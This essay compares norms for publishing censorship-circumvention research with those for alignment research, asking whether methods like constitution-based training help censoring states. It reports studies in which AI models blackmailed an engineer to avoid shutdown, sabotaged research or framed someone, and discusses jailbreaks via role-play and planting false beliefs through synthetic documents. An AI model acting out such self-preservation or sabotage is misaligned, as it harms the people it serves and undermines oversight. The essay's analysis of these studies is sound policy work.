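The practices of censorship researchers suit work on jailbreaks better than most alignment research, which produces general methods for training models. A jailbreak resembles a gap in a filter because it affects particular products and their developers can fix it.

### A method the censor may want

A researcher who publishes a way around the Great Firewall is working against the censor. But an alignment method gives developers more control over what their models say, and a censoring state may demand that control. Ball and Hackemann call such methods "purpose-agnostic" because they don't determine whose values a model will follow.

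*Open Character Training* (Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues, 2025) used one procedure to train three small open-weight models on 11 personalities, each described in a list of about ten first-person statements. One was loving, another put the flourishing of humanity above all else, and a third hid malice in helpful-sounding advice. Training also made different models more alike, raising the average correlation between their rankings of about 150 character traits from 0.44 to 0.87. But the procedure mostly changed the manner of the answers, and a censor cares more about the content.

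Tor reduces states' control, whereas a better alignment method can increase it. This difference remains even if circumvention tools are neutral too, as defenders of alignment research can argue, since Tor hides criminals as well as dissidents and the people who publish its design accept that. How much control an alignment method adds depends on which parts of it work for any set of values.

### What "Teaching Claude Why" found

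In 2025 Anthropic reported that AI models from several companies sometimes behaved badly in its tests using fictional dilemmas. Some blackmailed an engineer to avoid a shutdown. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) looked for training that would prevent this. They concluded that Claude's safety training had consisted mostly of ordinary chats and gave the model too little guidance for acting on its own with software tools. In those situations it fell back on what it had read about AIs, probably including science fiction.

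Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved 22% of the time across three tests that gave it chances to blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. Training on about 10,000 examples of an AI resisting similar temptations reduced the rate only to 15%. When the examples also showed the AI reasoning about its values, the rate fell to about 3%, and a larger set of these examples reduced it to about 1%.

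Another kind of training data consisted of conversations in which the user faces the dilemma and Claude gives advice. Training on three million tokens (words or pieces of words) of these conversations worked as well as training on about 85 million tokens of examples that resembled the tests. The model trained on advice also did better in a broader audit of its behavior.

Kutasov and colleagues also trained models on documents about Claude's constitution, "a detailed description of Anthropic's intentions for Claude's values and behavior" (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, *Claude's Constitution*, 2026). They added stories about AIs behaving well, none written to target blackmail. Together the documents and stories cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. In separate experiments, the benefit of the documents lasted through later reinforcement learning, in which a model practices tasks and receives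 rewards. But 19% is still high, and Kutasov and colleagues don't think these methods would stop a model from learning to cheat if its rewards encouraged cheating.

### What a state could reuse

The procedure for producing the documents hardly depends on the values in them:

1. A model lists about a hundred types of document, such as blog posts and podcast transcripts.
2. It divides them into several thousand subtypes.
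3. It drafts documents of each subtype that fit the constitution.
4. A fresh copy of the model checks each draft against the constitution and rewrites it.
5. The model scores the results, and the researchers discard the poor ones.

Kutasov and colleagues published several of the prompts with a placeholder for the constitution, where a state could insert its own text. China's internet regulator already has some material it could use. Ball and Hackemann report that in May 2024 it revealed plans for a chatbot based partly on Xi Jinping's 14-point political philosophy.

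A state could also reuse the experiments' findings. Examples work better when they include reasons, and training on documents teaches a model the constitution better than training on questions and answers. For the advice data, the most important step was having Claude rewrite each answer to fit the constitution. Without that step, the trained model misbehaved 19% of the time.

Other parts may be harder for a censor to reuse. Claude wrote and corrected the training data, and it might refuse to do that for a censor. This would be a small obstacle, because Maiya and colleagues used GLM 4.5 Air, an open-weight Chinese model, to write examples for all their personalities, including the malicious one.

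A more serious obstacle is that the new documents may contradict what the model has already learned. *Believe It or Not* (Slocum, Minder et al., 2025) used the same kind of training to teach a model false claims, with 40,000 invented documents for each claim. The model usually kept asserting plausible falsehoods, such as a made-up story about a golfer, even after four rounds of counterarguments from another model. Claims that contradicted basic knowledge, such as a false law of gravity, were much less stable. Documents denying the Tiananmen Square massacre might therefore fail in a model trained on accounts of it, unless the developer had also filtered its original training data. Teaching the model that discussing the massacre harms social stability would probably be easier, because that doesn't contradict a basic fact.

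Kutasov and colleagues also tested only whether good behavior spread to new situations. People widely condemn blackmail in their writing, so the model had a lot to build on. Political taboos can be lists of names and dates that don't follow from any principle, and a censor may do just as well by training a model directly on such a list. The method would be more useful for questions that nobody had thought to list.

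### DeepSeek-R1-Safe

In September 2025 the Chinese technology company Huawei announced DeepSeek-R1-Safe, a modified version of the open-weight model DeepSeek-R1. Huawei developed it with Zhejiang University, using 1,000 of its own AI chips. According to Reuters' *China's Huawei co-develops DeepSeek model, improves censoring*, DeepSeek itself had no apparent involvement. Huawei said the model was "nearly 100 percent successful" at defending against harms that included toxic speech, incitement to illegal activities and politically sensitive content. It gave no separate figure for political content. Success fell to 40% when users disguised their requests, for example through role-playing or coded text. The model lost less than 1% of its general performance.

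*DeepSeek-R1-Safe 框架* ("DeepSeek-R1-Safe framework"), from Zhejiang University and Huawei, describes the developers' method. They wrote training examples in Chinese and English, based on Chinese and foreign laws and on "core values", with safe answers and the reasoning behind them. They trained the model on these examples, then applied reinforcement learning with methods such as RLHF (reinforcement learning from human feedback). In RLHF, people compare answers, a second model learns to predict their preferences, and the chatbot learns to give answers that the second model scores highly.

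This is a clear case of published alignment methods being used to enforce political rules. It doesn't show that this depended on any recent paper, because researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind had already described the basis of RLHF in 2017.

An earlier model with the same name needed even less. *Safety Evaluation and Enhancement of DeepSeek Models in Chinese Contexts* (Zhang, Lei and colleagues, 2025) describes how China Unicom, a state-owned telephone company, retrained the whole DeepSeek-R1 series on about 50,000 examples of safe answers and general reasoning. The company used ordinary supervised training, in which a model learns to imitate the examples. Nearly all of the paper's 14 references are to model reports, surveys and tests, and none are to work on RLHF or Anthropic's work on constitutions.

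Holding back new alignment papers in 2025 would probably not have stopped either project. Newer research could still help with the weakness Huawei reported. Maiya and colleagues found that personalities trained with their method were harder to break than ones set by instructions alone. Nobody has shown that this carries over to political refusals, but a developer whose success rate drops to 40% has a reason to try the method.

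### Nobody to warn and nothing to patch

Kutasov and colleagues had no flaw to report, so coordinated disclosure would have achieved little. A six-month delay would have left the method exactly as useful to a censor and made no user safer.

A delay could help if somebody used it to prepare. Ball and Hackemann want standard tests that show what a model suppresses, cover politics worldwide and don't need the developer's cooperation. Early warning of a method that makes censorship harder to notice could help the people who build these tests prepare for it. For example, Liu and colleagues found that in Chinese, models more often deflected a political request instead of refusing it. A test that counted only refusals would miss these deflections. Even a good test helps users less than a patch does, because it shows them that a model is censored but doesn't provide the missing answers.

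### No key to keep secret

Under Kerckhoffs's principle, Tor can publish its design because a few replaceable items, such as bridge addresses, stay secret. A training method has no equivalent secret. The constitution used in training is a little like a key, since changing it changes the result, but Anthropic publishes its constitution and a censor would write its own.

Some practical knowledge does stay private. Kutasov and colleagues warn that other organizations may run into details that the paper doesn't document, and that other models may respond differently. The missing details slow both censors and university groups that want to check the results, but only until somebody works them out.

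### No way to take a method back

Tor can replace a bridge address that leaks, but a published method stays public, as do the weights of a released model. Zhejiang University and Huawei have put their model weights online for anyone to download. Liu and colleagues point out that a rule on a company's servers affects only that company's service, while a rule in the weights is in every copy, including copies that people run or modify in other countries.

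A paper that attacks a circumvention tool can't be taken back either, but the tool's developers recover by changing it. People can also change a downloaded model. Perplexity's *R1 1776* describes how the American company retrained DeepSeek-R1 to remove Communist Party censorship, but this doesn't help someone in Chengdu who can use only approved chatbots.

For that person, a jailbreak may be the closest thing to a circumvention tool. Ball and Hackemann discuss the view that jailbreaks are a kind of "freedom insurance", much as VPNs are for people behind a national firewall. On this view, research that makes models resist jailbreaks is like upgrading the firewall. They present this view as an alternative to their own. The same jailbreaks can also help criminals.

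### Fewer traces of use

Outsiders can test the GFW every day and record when it changes, but an AI company can adopt a published method without anyone outside noticing. Individual acts of censorship by chatbots are also harder to see. Liu and colleagues note that researchers can find and count deleted social media posts, but only the user who asked sees a chatbot's refusal.

Researchers can still collect refusals by asking the questions themselves. *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* describes AI Watchman, a system that regularly asks models to repeat text on 421 topics. It detected changes that OpenAI had not announced. In August 2025 GPT-4.1 began refusing much more material about Israel, and in early September GPT-5 began refusing text about medication abortion.

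Such tests can show when a change happened but seldom why. Liu and colleagues found that Chinese-developed models refused requests to help organize people more often than requests to help express an opinion, even when the activity was peaceful and supported the government. This matches earlier findings about censorship of Chinese social media. But their experiments can't show whether the pattern came from the original training data, later safety training or a separate filter.

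Comparing two routes to the same model sometimes helps locate the source of a refusal. *Can Open-Weight Models Compete on Financial Text Comprehension?* (2026) reports that the Chinese model Kimi K2.6 refused 20 questions as "high risk" when the researchers used its developer's interface. It answered all 20 when identical requests reached the same developer's systems through another company's service. The refusals therefore probably came from a filter on the developer's interface, not from the model's weights. A company can add such a filter without using any research on training models.

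The contrast with the GFW is smaller than it seems, because even dated changes to the GFW seldom proved that its engineers had learned from a paper. AI companies also publish reports about how they train their models. According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), the developers used "the constitutional AI approach", an Anthropic method from 2022 in which a model judges answers against written principles. This is direct evidence that a leading Chinese company used a published alignment method. The passage concerns the model's general performance and doesn't mention politics, so it isn't evidence that the method was used for censorship.

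### Well-funded laboratories on both sides

According to the argument from unequal resources, publishing papers about the GFW is defensible because tool developers depend on public knowledge more than the censor does. In AI, companies in both the United States and China can afford their own experiments. A paper may save them time, but they could find out much of what it reports themselves. It is more useful to those who can't, including university researchers, small companies and governments with few AI engineers.

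These groups have the resources to use some of the methods. Maiya and colleagues worked with models small enough for a university group to train. Their last training stage used about 12,000 generated transcripts for each model and personality. They released their code, data and trained models. Ball and Hackemann rate the computing power needed as very high for filtering a model's original training data and moderate to high for later training. Hidden instructions and output filters need much less.

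A small government could therefore censor a chatbot without any new research, by adding instructions to an existing model, though the results can be crude. Ball and Hackemann describe how Elon Musk had the Grok model altered to fit his political views, apparently through its hidden instructions. Some of the changes also led it to praise Hitler. A government that wanted to avoid such accidents would have reason to prefer a method that teaches a consistent set of values. Simple alternatives weaken the case for withholding alignment methods, but better methods could still make censorship more reliable.

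### Who benefits from safer AI

Safer AI could help almost everyone, whereas a way around the GFW helps the people who use it. People in China could benefit too, since they have as much reason as anyone to fear an AI agent that blackmails its operators. Kutasov and colleagues hope that other leading laboratories will apply similar techniques. The Menlo Report's principle of justice supports publishing alignment research, because the people who risk stricter censorship would also share in the benefits.

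Chinese developers may deliver the safety benefits and the censorship together. After China Unicom trained DeepSeek-R1, the model's refusal rate for sexist requests rose by 69 percentage points. In a separate multiple-choice test, its accuracy at recognizing incitement to separatism rose by 72 points. *Towards Understanding the Safety Boundaries of DeepSeek Models* (2025) describes a Chinese safety test that puts subversion of state power in the same category as terrorism, ethnic hatred and pornography. Training a model to do well on such a category will make it both safer and more censored.

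Models trained with foreign methods may also pick up some foreign values. *Made-in China, Thinking in America* (2025) used two standard surveys of moral and social values and found that Chinese models tended to favor American values, despite the Chinese government's instructions. Possible reasons include training methods designed in the United States and the large amount of English text in the training data. This is only mildly reassuring, since a model can give American answers to a survey and still refuse to discuss Tiananmen.

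### Are papers on detecting circumvention traffic a closer parallel?

The papers by Xue and colleagues on recognizing VPN and proxy traffic resemble alignment research more closely than papers on getting around a filter do. A censor can use the detection methods directly, and withholding the code offers little protection.

The two kinds of research are useful to publish for different reasons. Few people other than censors need to identify proxy traffic, so most of the benefit of a detection paper comes from warning users and developers. The benefit of "Teaching Claude Why" comes from using its method. If Anthropic withheld the method, other laboratories couldn't use it to make their own models safer.

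Detection papers more closely resemble research on making models keep refusing a request when users rephrase or disguise it. Censors have an obvious use for that work, as Huawei's 40% figure shows, but it also protects the public.

The closest parallel to general training methods may be ordinary security research that censors later borrow. For example, MESA followed earlier work on criminals' hosting companies when it identified proxy providers. The researchers who did that work could hardly have shown others how to find those companies without also showing MESA.
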